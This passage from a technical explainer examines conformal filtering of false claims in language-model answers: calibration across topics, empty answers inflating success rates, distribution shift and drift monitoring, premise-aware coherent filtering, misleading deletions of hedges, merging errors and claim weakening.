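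The network learns from one set of past answers and the limit comes from another, so the overall guarantee holds even if the network is poor. A poor network only leaves the success rate uneven across topics.

They tested this on eight topics, with 300 answers per topic from each model. The table shows success rates at a target of 80%.

| | Single cut-off | Adaptive | Separate cut-off per topic |
|---|---|---|---|
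| Mistral 7B, inventions | 85.6% | 81.0% | 80.1% |
| Mistral 7B, landmarks | 73.3% | 79.0% | 80.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B, films | 87.7% | 80.0% | 80.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B, artworks | 65.1% | 81.2% | 80.0% |
| Average distance from target, Mistral | 3.6 points | 0.9 points | 0.3 points |
| Average distance from target, Gemma | 6.5 points | 0.9 points | 0.5 points |

The adaptive method nearly matches separate calibration without being given the topic. Cherian and colleagues' method, which had the topic labels, was off by 1.6 points for Mistral and 2.1 for Gemma, mostly because it was too strict.

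But the adaptive method keeps almost no more text than the single cut-off. With Mistral, it removed 82.0% of the correct claims, compared with 82.2% for the single cut-off, so it mainly moves deletions from easy topics to hard ones. Its results also vary more between random splits of the data, so a developer who calibrates only once could get an unusually poor result.

### How empty answers inflate the success rate

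All these success rates count an empty answer as a success. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Yi Chen and colleagues (March 2026) introduce measures that show when this happens. Here are ten invented answers after filtering. An answer is "sufficient" if it contains enough correct information to answer the question.

| Answer | True claims in draft | True claims kept | False claims kept | Draft sufficient? | Filtered answer sufficient? |
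|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 5 | 3 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | Yes | No |
| 4 | 5 | 2 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | 4 | 0 | 0 | Yes | No |
| 6 | 5 | 0 | 0 | Yes | No |
| 7 | 3 | 0 | 0 | Yes | No |
| 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 | Yes | No |
| 9 | 2 | 0 | 0 | No | No |
| 10 | 3 | 0 | 0 | No | No |

The measures give very different impressions of this filter.

| Measure | Definition | Result |
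|---|---|---|
| Empirical factuality | Share of answers with no false claim, counting empty ones | 9/10 = 90% |
| Non-empty rate | Share of answers that keep at least one claim | 4/10 = 40% |
| Non-vacuous empirical factuality | Share of non-empty answers with no false claim | 3/4 = 75% |
| Power | Share of true claims kept, averaged over answers | 25% |
| Sufficient correctness | Share of answers that are sufficient | 80% before filtering, 30% after |
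| Conditional sufficient correctness | Share of sufficient drafts that remain sufficient | 3/8 = 38% |

*Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* expresses the relationship between the first three as a formula:

success rate = share empty + share non-empty × success rate among non-empty answers.

Here that is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.9. Two-thirds of the headline figure comes from answers that contain nothing.

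The last measure separates inadequate answers caused by the filter from those caused by the model. Answers 9 and 10 were inadequate before filtering, so only the other eight can show whether filtering made an answer inadequate. This is probably the best single number for someone deciding whether to install a filter, although it relies on a language model to judge which answers are sufficient.

Chen and colleagues tested open-weight models on biographies, mathematics problems and Google queries. They gave the models enough reference material to answer each question, so an empty reply was always a failure. At strict targets, every scoring method they compared on biographies kept few of the true claims, and many outputs were empty or nearly empty. The filter can only delete claims, so it can't repair a weak draft. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*, a 2026 paper, instead calibrates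 how the model samples whole answers.

### A test with several rounds of search

Rehman and Yeh report the same problem in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, from September 2026. Their system searches up to three times and uses what it has found to write the next query. A question about a director's child, for example, would require this. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o-mini on three question sets. At a target of 95%, 95.8% to 97.2% of results had no unsupported claim, compared with 55.6% to 76.0% without filtering. But the filter kept only 4% to 31% of the claims, and only 10% to 51% of the answers had any content.

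The figures for GPT-4o-mini on HotpotQA, a set of questions that need several documents, show what happens as the target rises.

| Target | Non-empty answers | Claims kept | Non-empty answers that are fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 79.8% | 53.4% | 76.9% |
| 90% | 51.8% | 27.9% | 83.8% |
| 92.5% | 32.5% | 16.1% | 85.1% |
| 95% | 10.8% | 5.2% | 78.5% |

Between the last two rows, the filter discards two-thirds of the remaining answers, and those left are less reliable than before. This could be chance, because each question set had only 60 questions, 30 for calibration and 30 for testing, so 10.8% is about three answers per test. Rehman and Yeh averaged over 100 random splits, but they reused the same 60 answers each time.

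The filter is also severe partly because the sample is small. With 30 past answers and α = 0.05, the cut-off is the highest of the 30 records, so one confident mistake can set it for every new answer.

Their support score may also be a cause. It measures how similar a claim is to a retrieved document and how similar that document is to the question. The claim "A beats B" is quite similar to a report on drug A, so it could score high even though the report doesn't support it.

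Repeated searching doesn't seem to be the cause. With Llama on HotpotQA at the 95% target, the filter left 21% of answers non-empty after a single search and 22% after repeated searching. A newer model doesn't solve the problem either. In the later tests in *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, which included GPT-6 Luna, the filter kept between 11% and 43% of claims at the same target.

### Small scorers and large ones

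Keeping more text requires better scores, which don't have to come from a bigger model. Chen and colleagues found that larger versions of Llama scored biography claims better, but larger versions of Qwen3 did worse. Asking the scorer for a number worked better than asking for true or false, and averaging several replies helped. Giving the scorer the reference material also helped, but asking it to reason step by step first made no consistent difference.

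Small entailment models matched or beat the large models' confidence scores on biographies. The best of them compared each claim with the whole reference document rather than with one sentence at a time. Chen and colleagues report that the small models need less than a hundredth of the computation. They estimate that a single pass over 2,000 tokens takes 14.4 trillion operations for gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, and 0.49 trillion for the entailment model DeBERTa, a factor of about 29. Averaging five replies per claim would raise that factor to nearly 150, which may explain their figure. At either ratio, a small model is the sensible first choice for the trial report.

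### When new answers differ from the old ones

The guarantee requires past and new answers to be exchangeable, and Chen and colleagues broke this condition in two ways. First, they filtered the output of small open models with a cut-off calibrated on 50 items written by GPT-4 and labelled by Mohri and Hashimoto. The success rate fell below target, especially at strict settings and most of all in mathematics. With one model, some entailment scorers stayed on target but kept far fewer true claims, and the pattern changed with other models. A developer therefore can't rely on somebody else's labelled answers to set the cut-off, even for the same kind of question.

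In the second test, the researchers replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in each answer with plausible false ones, using only false claims that a language model accepted as something it might have written. Unsurprisingly, the success rate dropped sharply. If each planted claim has an independent 10% chance of passing the filter and an answer contains three, the filter catches all three only 0.9³ ≈ 73% of the time.

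Planting false claims in the calibration answers as well can restore the guarantee, but only if the developer plants enough. The success rate stayed far below target with 25% planted in the new answers and 10% in the calibration answers. It recovered with 25% in both, but many more answers came out empty. Because the scores didn't separate the planted claims from the real ones, calibration restored the success rate by raising the cut-off.

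Even an unchanged model can break the guarantee if it runs with different settings from those used for calibration. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, varied only the temperature, which controls how evenly a model spreads its probability over the options, and the numerical precision, which operators often reduce to save memory. They tested eight small models on tasks with a fixed list of possible answers, where the system returns a set of options that should contain the right one 90% of the time. On the hard multiple-choice test MMLU-Pro, the set contained the right answer 90.2% of the time when the settings matched. Mismatched settings lowered this to 63.9% on average and 50.8% in the worst case. On a set of phone commands, the average effect was only a few percentage points.

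Doula and Mühlhäuser did not test claim filtering. Changes in settings would probably most affect filters that take scores from the model's own probabilities or from repeated drafts. A separate entailment model would give the same claim the same score under any settings, but the drafts might contain different mistakes. Doula and Mühlhäuser's simplest remedy is to calibrate under every setting the system might use and apply the strictest cut-off. This restored the target in nearly all cases but produced larger sets of options. In claim filtering, the same remedy would delete more text.

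If only the mix of questions has changed, a developer can give more weight to past answers that resemble the new questions. Noh and colleagues tried this after calibrating on easy medical questions and testing on hard ones. At a target of 80%, the success rate for medium-risk answers fell to 65% without reweighting. Reweighting raised it to 84% but cut retention from 77% to 56%. It did not help with high-risk answers, where the success rate went from 77% to 75%.

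*Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) applies the same idea using unlabelled questions from the new setting, and its method becomes stricter when few past answers resemble those questions. Weighting cannot help if the old data contain nothing similar. For example, nine labelled answers about drugs for adults contain no information about the mistakes the system makes on children's doses.

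### Checks before and after deployment

Before release, a developer should do the following:

1. Record the full configuration, including the model version, temperature, numerical precision, search system, splitter and scorer, and calibrate on answers produced with exactly that configuration.
2. Test on separate labelled answers and report the success rate with the non-empty rate, the success rate among non-empty answers, the share of true claims kept and conditional sufficient correctness.
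3. Repeat these measurements for each group that matters. With 30 answers in a group and a true success rate of 90%, the measured rate has a standard deviation of about 5.5 points, so a result of 80% could be bad luck. With 300 answers, it could not.
4. Run the system on harder questions than those used for calibration, and on drafts with planted false claims.
5. Have people check a sample of the labels if a model assigned them.

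After release, the developer can track the share of empty answers, the number of claims kept, the spread of scores and the mix of questions without any labels. These measures can show that something has changed, but people have to label a random sample of new answers to find out whether the filter is failing.

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) builds on a method that turns such a sample into a running test. Each new answer's record gets a rank p between 0 and 1, and a low p means that the answer contained a false claim with an unusually high score. An imaginary gambler starts with $1 and bets that something has changed. One simple bet multiplies the gambler's money by 1.5 − p after each answer. If nothing has changed, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the gambler breaks even on average. If p stays at 0.1, the money grows by 40% with each answer and passes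 $100 after 14 answers.

If nothing has changed, the gambler has at most a 1/c chance of ever reaching $c, so an alarm set at $100 has at most a 1% chance of ever going off falsely. WATCH adapts to mild changes in the questions by reweighting, and a second monitor that uses only the inputs helps identify the cause of an alarm. Both monitors may react if more users start asking about kidney disease, but only the first should react if a model update produces new kinds of mistakes on the same questions.

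The false-alarm limit is guaranteed only if ordinary traffic is exchangeable, and real traffic may not be. In *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, Han and Qu (2026) found that a monitor of this kind fired in at most 1 of 60 runs on exchangeable synthetic data, but also fired on real forecasting data. Questions to a chatbot also come in waves, for instance after a news story about a drug. A developer should first run the monitor on old traffic from a period when the filter worked, to see how often it gives false alarms.

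Some changes call for recalibration at once, while others call for a different response.

| What happens | What to do |
|---|---|
| The model, its settings, the search system, the splitter or the scorer changes | Recalibrate before release |
| The mix of questions changes, but similar past answers exist | Reweight them and check the result on new labels |
| Users ask a new kind of question with no similar past answers | Label new examples, and decline such questions until there are enough |
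| The monitor raises an alarm, or a group's success rate falls clearly below target | Find the cause and recalibrate on recent answers |
| Empty answers become more common while the success rate holds | Improve the scorer or the search, since recalibrating won't recover the lost text |

Labellers need to see the complete drafts, including the claims the filter deleted, because a new cut-off is calculated from the deleted false claims as well as any that reached users. A team that saves only what users saw can measure the success rate but can't calculate a new cut-off.

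## How deleting one claim changes the others

Deleting one sentence from an answer can change what a reader takes from the rest, because the sentences support, limit and refer to one another. So far, a filtered answer has counted as a success if every claim left in it is true, but that criterion does not account for such changes. Splitting an answer into claims can strip a claim of its context, and deletion can then remove the neighbouring claims that might have supplied it.

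The table shows six invented passages about drug A. In each one, everything left after the deletion is true.

| What is lost | Draft | After deletion | What the reader may think |
|---|---|---|---|
| A premise | Patients started at 150 mmHg on average. They therefore ended at 141. | They therefore ended at 141. | The figure must come from somewhere |
| An exception or limit | A lowers pressure by 9 mmHg. The trial excluded people with kidney disease. | A lowers pressure by 9 mmHg. | A does this for everyone |
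| A hedge | Patients on A had fewer strokes. With so few strokes, this could be chance. | Patients on A had fewer strokes. | A prevents strokes |
| An alternative | Swollen ankles can be a side effect of A. They can also be a sign of heart failure. | Swollen ankles can be a side effect of A. | The swelling is only the drug |
| What a word refers to | Forty patients also took a diuretic. Their pressure fell by 14 mmHg. | Their pressure fell by 14 mmHg. | Everyone's pressure fell by 14 |
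| Part of a list | A caused headaches, dizziness and fainting. | A caused headaches and dizziness. | Nobody fainted |

Losing a premise mostly leaves the reader unable to check a figure. The other five losses can leave the reader believing something false. Losing a limit or a hedge makes the remaining claim stronger, even though its wording hasn't changed.

Real scores can be low for true limits and hedges, though a filter with perfect scores would keep them all. *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (Hittesdorf, Salzetta and Cheng, 2026) describes a mathematics solution whose 12 claims were all correct. It relied on a valid but less common technique, so key steps did not reappear when the model wrote new drafts, and they scored zero for agreement. An exception that a model mentions in one draft and leaves out of the next five would also score zero.

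### What readers infer from silence

The philosopher Paul Grice explained in *Logic and Conversation* (1975) why a shortened list misleads. Listeners assume that a speaker is cooperating, which includes giving as much information as the conversation requires and not making claims without evidence. They therefore infer more than the words literally mean, and Grice called what they infer an implicature.

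A claim filter can make an incomplete answer look complete. Suppose someone asks which side effects a trial found, and the model writes "headaches, dizziness and fainting". If the filter deletes fainting because that claim's score is too low, the reader sees only "headaches and dizziness". The reader assumes that whoever answered had read the report and would have mentioned a third side effect, and so concludes that there wasn't one.

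In one of Grice's examples, a person planning a trip to France asks where a friend lives and is told, "Somewhere in the South of France." The answer is less specific than the listener needs, probably because the speaker doesn't know the town and won't guess. A filter similarly removes claims that lack enough support. But unlike the vague answer, a list with one item deleted looks complete, so the reader can't tell that anything is missing.

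In an example from Mohri and Hashimoto, GPT-4 was asked to name the actors in *Fast and Furious* and listed 20. The filter cut the list to 14, dropping Helen Mirren and Kurt Russell among others, but kept a closing remark that the list includes main characters from the entire franchise. That remark makes readers more likely to take the 14 as the full cast.

Speakers can cancel an implicature by adding a few words, such as "among others". The step that joins the remaining claims could add such words too, but its input would have to indicate that the filter had deleted something.

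### One John Estes out of four

In another of Mohri and Hashimoto's examples, deleting claims removes the alternatives from the answer. GPT-4 was asked to write about John Estes and replied that the name may refer to four people: a blues musician known as Sleepy John Estes, a Texas politician, an American football player and a screenwriter. It added that it was hard to give details on the correct one without more information.

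After filtering, the answer contained only the claims that Sleepy John Estes was an American blues guitarist, songwriter and vocalist who was born in 1899 and died in 1977. A user who wanted the football player would get a short, confident biography of someone else. The unfiltered draft had errors, but it would have shown that user the problem.

The paper prints only the draft and the final text, so we can't tell which step lost the warning. The splitter may have skipped it because it isn't a fact about anyone, the filter may have deleted it, or the merging step may have left it out. The last is quite likely because the merging prompt gives GPT-4 the original request and a set of facts, with instructions to construct an answer from them. If the request is for a biography and the facts all concern one man, GPT-4 would naturally write that man's biography.

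In *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, Chiang and Lee (2024) studied the opposite mistake, in which a model combines several people into one. They collected 500 names that each belong to several people on Wikipedia (4.6 on average) and had models write biographies from retrieved passages. Llama 2 13B gave "Dick Hanley" the birth year of a swimmer and the death date of an American football figure. Wikipedia supports each fact separately, so the biography's FActScore is 100%, although the man it describes never existed.

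To fix this, they group the facts that a reader would take to be about the same person, find the Wikipedia page that best matches the group, and check every fact in the group against that page alone. For a biography that blended three men named John Hemming, this lowered the score from 100% to 71%. It wouldn't catch the John Estes answer, because everything left in that answer is about the same musician, and grouping can't detect that a whole group is missing.

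### Keeping a claim only with its premises

Researchers have a worked-out remedy for only one kind of damage, lost premises. Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues developed this remedy in *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025), mainly for mathematics, where a step makes sense only if the reader has seen the steps it uses.

One example is a word problem about the cost of six weeks of physical therapy, with two-hour sessions twice a week at $125 an hour. The ordinary filter deleted the step that calculates the $250 price of a session but kept the conclusion "So he paid 250 × 12". Both steps are correct, but without the first, the reader can't see where 250 comes from.

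They call an answer coherently factual if its claims y₁, …, yₙ, in that order, satisfy the following condition:

each yᵢ is deducible from y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁, the question, and accepted background knowledge.

"Deducible" has no formal definition here, because a step that is obvious to a mathematician may not be obvious to a schoolchild. Human annotators decide whether each claim is deducible. This condition is stricter than requiring each claim to be true, since a true claim fails if nothing before it supports it.

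To apply this, the system needs to know which claims rest on which. GPT-4o reads the numbered claims and draws a graph with an arrow from each premise to each claim that uses it. A claim's ancestors are all the claims it rests on, directly or through other claims. The prompt tells GPT-4o to draw an arrow even where the reasoning is wrong. This helped in one solution where a true claim followed from a false one, because the arrow prevented the true claim from being kept without the false one, which would have been distracting.

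The filter then works in two passes:

1. Delete every claim that scores at or below the cut-off.
2. Go through the rest from premises to conclusions, and delete any claim that has lost an ancestor.

A claim's effective score is the lowest of its own score and its ancestors' scores. The claim that A beats B (c6) scored 0.75, but it depends on A's figure (c1, 0.95) and B's figure (c5, 0.70). The filter therefore treats c6 as if it had scored 0.70, and deletes it whenever it deletes c5.

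Calibration also changes. As the developer raises the cut-off step by step, the answer shrinks but always contains the ancestors of every claim left in it. For each past answer, the developer records the lowest cut-off at which the remaining answer is coherently factual and stays so at every higher cut-off. The rest of the procedure is unchanged. For the draft about drug A, the recorded cut-off would be 0.70 instead of 0.75, because c6 is now removed whenever c5 is.

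A developer could instead calibrate the ordinary filter and then apply the premise rule to its output, as Rubin-Toles and colleagues also tried. This produces coherent answers, but the error rate falls below the one requested because the premise rule removes more false claims after calibration. At the same requested error rate, this method keeps fewer claims than calibrating with the rule in place.

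The guarantee that at least 1 − α of answers are coherently factual doesn't depend on good graphs, provided that people judge the resulting answers directly. A bad graph produces bad candidate answers, which raise the cut-off, so more claims are removed. But judging every possible subset of the claims takes a lot of work, so the researchers mostly had annotators label each claim once, asking whether it would be true if its ancestors were. These labels do depend on the graph, but the guarantee still held on the mathematics problems when the researchers checked the results against direct judgments of whole answers.

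### Results in mathematics and reasoning

Rubin-Toles and colleagues used the MATH problems and GPT-4 answers from Mohri and Hashimoto's experiment. Their filter kept close to 80% of the claims at 90% coherent factuality, and nearly 90% of the claims at 85% coherent factuality. The ordinary filter missed its targets when judged by this stricter standard. A crude version of the premise rule, which keeps a claim only if every earlier claim survives, usually kept fewer claims, so knowing the actual dependencies helped retain more of them.

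Researchers also tested whether a filtered answer is easier to build on when the remaining claims are coherent. They gave GPT-4 the original question and the filtered answer and told it to complete the solution. When GPT-4 had no filtered answer to start from, 28% of its solutions contained an error.

| Error rate α used for filtering | Errors after completing a coherent answer | Errors after completing an ordinarily filtered answer |
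|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10% | 26% |
| 0.10 | 11% | 17% |
| 0.15 | 14% | 19% |

The difference is largest at the strictest setting, where an ordinary filter removes a lot of text without regard to structure. The remaining steps were apparently of little use to GPT-4. Coherent answers were also easier to grade. GPT-4o, used as the grader, flagged nonexistent errors in 17% of coherent answers and 32% of ordinary ones. This comparison covered only pairs in which the two answers differed and either both contained false claims or neither did.

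The premise rule can also remove a correct result. In a problem about how many $1,000 pairs of shoes Jessica can buy in a year, the ordinary filter kept the right answer, six, but removed most of the working. The coherent version stopped at the $6,000 she would save. A student checking the working may prefer the coherent version, but someone who only wants the number will prefer the ordinary filter. Overall, at α = 0.1, 64% of the error-free answers included a correct final answer with either method.

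Later tests suggest that less text survives. Hittesdorf and colleagues report that filtering with the original scores, which are based on how often claims recur, can remove up to 60% of true claims at strict error rates. In their example of a solution with 12 correct claims, the original method kept none, while their own scoring method kept nine.

They combine recurrence with up to 29 other features, such as a claim's position and how many others it connects to, and tune the weights to keep as many true claims as possible. During training, they replace each keep-or-delete decision with a probability, so that small changes in the weights have measurable effects. The finished filter still either keeps or deletes each claim. On 202 mathematics problems answered by GPT-5-mini, at α = 0.03, the filter kept 1.76 claims per answer with the new scores, up 141% from 0.73 with the original ones. The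 answers averaged 7.3 claims, so it still discarded about three-quarters of them.

Two of the scorer's most influential features were a claim's number of connections and its position in the answer, neither of which directly measures whether the claim is true. Hittesdorf and colleagues acknowledge that their scorer may do worse on reasoning that is well structured but wrong.

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Conformal Reasoning with Valid Factuality Control for Large Language Models*, found even lower retention on a question-answering dataset, where the original premise filter kept 17% of claims on average and often none. Their system checks the answer as the model builds it. After each new claim, it scores the risk of the whole answer so far, adding a small penalty for length so that the score can only go up, and it stops when the score crosses a calibrated limit. Answers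 built this way improved accuracy in later reasoning tasks by 18.77% on average.

The order of the claims matters when an answer is stopped early. If the draft about drug A states the exclusion third, stopping after that claim gives the ideal answer, but if the exclusion comes last, as caveats often do, stopping early omits it.

Wang and colleagues also offer the opposite guarantee, that the answer contains every true claim with probability at least 1 − α, but this means keeping some false ones. With drug A's scores, the user would see the exclusion and both unsupported claims about B.

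### Text without clear premises

Rubin-Toles and colleagues also tried to draw graphs for the FActScore biographies, but the results were nonsensical. Some graphs contained cycles, in which two claims are each a premise of the other, so no order puts premises first. They explain that biographies have no inherent direction from premise to conclusion. For example, we can't deduce that Sharad Kumar won a medal from the fact that he was born in Bihar.

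Claims in a biography mostly depend on one another for context rather than as premises. "He" needs a name to refer to, a medal needs the competition it was won in, and all the claims need to be about the same person. Filtering removed the alternatives from the John Estes answer, but no claim about one of the four men was a premise for a claim about another. A filter with a perfect graph of premises would therefore still have accepted that answer.

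Graph quality also varied with the model. GPT-4o's first ten graphs for mathematics problems all met the researchers' requirements and needed 1.8 edits on average to match graphs drawn by hand. Llama 3.1 70B's graphs needed 10.7 edits on average, and only four of the ten met the requirements. GPT-4o also did poorly with long answers. Newer models probably draw better graphs, but they can't find a deductive order in text that doesn't have one.

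Scientific writing falls between mathematics and biography. Mo, Tan and Zhang point out in *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (July 2026) that the true dependencies between scientific claims may be unavailable. Their system estimates them during generation. It compares each new claim with every earlier one and gives the pair three scores, for dependence in meaning, in mathematics, and in cause and effect. If the highest score passes a threshold, the system adds an arrow between the two claims.

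If the threshold is too low, the graph fills with false premises, and deleting one claim also deletes many good ones. Conclusions can stay in the answer after their supporting claims are deleted if the threshold is too high. For drug A, "A lowers pressure by 9 mmHg" and "the trial excluded people with kidney disease" are closely related in meaning, so a low threshold might connect them. But the arrow would run from whichever claim came first, and that order doesn't show which claim limits the other.

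Mo and colleagues report keeping 80% of claims at a 90% target, compared with 65% for filters that treat claims as independent. Their results need caution because some of the figures disagree. For example, they give GPT-4's accuracy on a set of physics problems as both 43.5% and 45.8%, and their full system scores lower on that set (50.1%) than a version with fewer parts (53.1%). Their mention of failed biography graphs repeats the earlier paper's wording, so it isn't a second finding.

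### Why the premise rule doesn't restore the exclusion

At the earlier cut-off of 0.72, the ordinary filter kept c6, the claim that A beats B. The premise rule removes it because c5 falls below the cut-off. This is a clear improvement, but it depends on c5 being deleted. If recalibration brought the cut-off below 0.70, both claims about B would return, each appearing to support the other.

The rule doesn't help when c3, the exclusion of people with kidney disease, is deleted. c3 isn't a premise of c1, because the researchers could have measured a 9 mmHg reduction whoever they enrolled. Instead, c3 limits who the finding applies to. The remaining answer, c1 and c2, is coherently factual but still misleading for a patient with kidney disease.

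The theory behind the premise rule excludes limits of this kind. Rubin-Toles and colleagues assume that adding claims to an unacceptable set can't make it acceptable. This is reasonable for deductions, since a proof with a false step stays wrong however many steps follow. But c1 alone is misleading, and adding the limit in c3 fixes it.

Telling the annotators to reject misleading answers wouldn't solve this by itself. At any cut-off from 0.90 to just below 0.95, only c1 survives, and the annotators would reject it. The cut-off recorded for this draft would therefore be 0.95, which deletes every claim. If many past answers contained limits with low scores, calibration would raise the cut-off and leave more answers empty. The filter needs a different way of choosing which claims to keep together.

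Such a rule first has to find the limits. An entailment check won't find them, because the report supports c1 with or without c3. *SEPSIS* (2023), a study of deception, sorts the information that lies of omission leave out by whether it answers who, what, when, where or why. These questions would make a reasonable first test, because c3 answers "who?" for c1 and c2 answers "when?". One could then ask a model whether a reader who saw only c1 would apply it to people or periods that the report doesn't cover.

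The second decision is what to do when a limit scores below the cut-off. The three main options are shown here with a cut-off of 0.72 and the premise rule applied.

| Rule for a finding and its limit | Result for drug A | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the finding if its limit is deleted | Nothing remains | One doubtful limit empties the answer |
| Keep the limit whenever the finding is kept | c1, c2 and c3 remain | A false limit gets through on the finding's score |
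| Write both as one claim and score it | Depends on the new score | An error in the limit removes the finding too |

The first option leaves the answer empty because c2 refers back to c1 and c6 depends on it. The third is the fix for splitting described earlier. The second gives the best result here and works with conformal calibration. Answers still shrink until nothing is left as the cut-off rises, so the proof still holds if the developer applies the same rule to the past answers.

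Calibration then accounts for false limits. Suppose that, of the nine past answers, the one with a record of 0.55 contains a false limit that scored only 0.30, attached to a true finding that scored 0.85. The new rule keeps that false limit until the cut-off reaches 0.85, so the answer's record rises to 0.85. At α = 0.2, this raises the cut-off from 0.72 to 0.85. Drug A's answer still consists of c1, c2 and c3, but other answers would lose any true claims that scored between 0.72 and 0.85.

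The rule therefore works best if limits are usually true. That seems plausible for a caveat copied from a report, but less so for one a model adds out of habit, such as "results may vary by age". Checking limits against the report with an entailment model before attaching them would reduce the risk.

### Errors in merging

After filtering, a model turns the remaining claims back into prose. Mohri and Hashimoto's guarantee extends to that prose only if the model adds and removes nothing. Their printed results show that the model still makes small additions, although it is prompted not to.

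The biography of Sharad Kumar, an Indian para-athlete, contains a broken reference. In GPT-4's draft, Kumar had polio as a child, which affected his left leg, and "despite this" he trained as a high jumper. The filter removed the polio claim. In the final text, Kumar pursues his passion "despite his condition", but the text doesn't name the condition, so readers have to guess what it was and may guess wrong.

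In the same biography, the merged text introduces Kumar's bronze medal at the Tokyo Paralympics with "most notably". The draft called it his first Paralympic medal but didn't rank it above his others, which included a gold at the Asian Para Games. In the biography of Roxana Diaz, a Venezuelan athlete, the draft listed the World Championships among the competitions where she represented her country. The merged text says she competed for Venezuela in various competitions and "has also participated in the World Championships", which suggests that the World Championships weren't one of those competitions.

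These additions are minor, but linking words can cause larger errors. A model that has to join c1 and c6 might write "A lowers systolic pressure by 9 mmHg, so it beats B". The word "so" adds a claim that 9 mmHg is enough to show A is better, which no one has scored or labelled. Similarly, joining two true claims about a patient with "because" adds a causal claim. Fluent prose needs such links, so a prompt that demands coherent prose without added reasoning sets conflicting requirements.

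Some additions are harmless. For a question about the eighth season of *The Walking Dead*, the merged answer added that the show "has at least 8 seasons", which follows from the question's premise. An addition should be allowed if it follows from the surviving claims, because a ban on all new wording would be too strict.

One way to apply that test is to split the merged text again and compare the new claims with the old ones. A new claim that doesn't follow from the old ones is an addition, and an old claim that doesn't follow from the new ones is a loss. Linking words need a separate check because splitters tend to drop them. Mohri and Hashimoto suggest showing the list of claims beside the prose so users can check the merging. That would expose "most notably", but it wouldn't reveal the missing exclusion of people with kidney disease, which appears in neither the list nor the prose.

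The safest option is to print the claims as a list instead of merging them into a paragraph. This prevents false links between claims but doesn't repair broken references, and a tidy list may look even more complete than a paragraph.

### True facts arranged to mislead

Merging can also change the order of the facts, and readers tend to assume that events happened in the order they read them and that earlier ones caused later ones. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) introduces MontageLie, which tests whether automatic checkers detect this, using misleading summaries made entirely of true events.

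In one example, Mike was violent towards Amy, who then left him and later went out with John. A misleading version puts Amy's outing with John before the violence, which suggests that she provoked it, even though each statement is still true.

The researchers started with 1,303 summaries of television episodes and books. GPT-4o-mini listed the events in each summary, a program shuffled them by a controlled amount, and the model rewrote them one at a time as if each had happened after the one before it. People checked 200 of the rewritten summaries and found that nearly all had changed the meaning without changing the events.

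The measure was the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a checker scores an accurate summary above a misleading one, so guessing gives 50%. FActScore, using GPT-4o-mini, got 50.5%, because splitting the text into separate facts discards their order. The same model got 64.2% when it read the whole summary against the source, the best result of any existing checker in the test. The models tested were small or from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones may well do better when they read whole texts. A better model wouldn't remove FActScore's problem, though, because the problem is in its design.

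Zheng and colleagues propose a checker, DoveScore, that separates events from descriptions and also scores the order of the events:

order score = 1 − (pairs of events in the wrong order ÷ all pairs).

Suppose a text describes the outing, then the violence, then the breakup. Two of the three pairs are in the wrong order, so the order score is 1/3. DoveScore multiplies this by the share of true events, so the text scores 33%, while FActScore gives it 100%. DoveScore averaged 65.3%, only about one point above GPT-4o-mini reading the whole text. It got 57.9% on the least shuffled summaries, which are the hardest to detect.

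MontageLie tests changes to the order of events, and a check on order doesn't detect deletions. If a filter removed the violence from Amy's story, the reader would learn only that she left Mike and later went out with John. Both events are true and in the right order, so DoveScore would be 100%, even though the reader would no longer know why she left.

Research on half-truths comes closer to this problem. *Beware of deception* (2023) defines a half-truth as a partially true statement that intentionally omits details that would significantly change its meaning. Its example is a statement that electronic gadgets are mandatory for an electronic census, which omits that the government will provide them, so people might think they have to buy one. A filter that leaves "A lowers systolic pressure by 9 mmHg" without the exclusion affects a reader in the same way, although the omission is not intentional.

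A fact checker looking for half-truths has to search for details that a speaker left out, but a filter already has a list of the claims it deleted. Before returning an answer, the system could ask a model whether any deleted claim would change how a reader understands the remaining ones, and then check that claim against the source. For drug A, this should pick out c3 and find it in the trial report. This check can't recover a limit that the draft never mentioned. If the trial had enrolled only men and the draft hadn't included that, the system would have to search the report for it.

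## Weakening or regenerating instead of deleting

Many of the problems with deletion come from the gaps it leaves in an answer. A system can avoid some of these problems by weakening a doubtful claim, or replacing it with a less specific one, and it can also discard the whole draft and look for a better one. Mohri and Hashimoto's guarantee already allows both weakening and deletion.

### A ladder of weaker claims

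Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, call their version of weakening selective abstraction. It works as follows:

1. The model writes a draft and splits it into claims.
2. It states its confidence in each claim, from 0 to 100.
3. For each claim below the cut-off, it writes a ladder of weaker versions. Each step makes one detail more general, starting with the detail the model is least sure of, and must follow from the step before. "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw, Poland" becomes "in Poland" and then "in Europe". The last step is no claim at all.
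4. The model scores every version, taking the original claim's confidence into account. A weaker version should score at least as high, since it is true whenever the original is.
5. The system keeps the most specific version that scores above the cut-off, or deletes the claim if none does.
6. The model joins the remaining claims into prose.

Suppose the three versions of the claim about Curie score 60, 85 and 97. A cut-off of 80 gives "in Poland" and a cut-off of 90 gives "in Europe". A filter that only deletes would drop her birthplace in both cases.

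Goren and colleagues checked 582 steps in the ladders by hand and found that 96.2% were less specific than the step before and followed from it. Most of the remaining steps changed a different part of the claim, which can introduce a new error.

### Measuring what remains

To compare weakening with deletion, we need to know how much information each one leaves. Goren and colleagues measure a claim's information by how few things fit it:

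information = 1 − log(things that fit the claim) ÷ log(all things of that kind).

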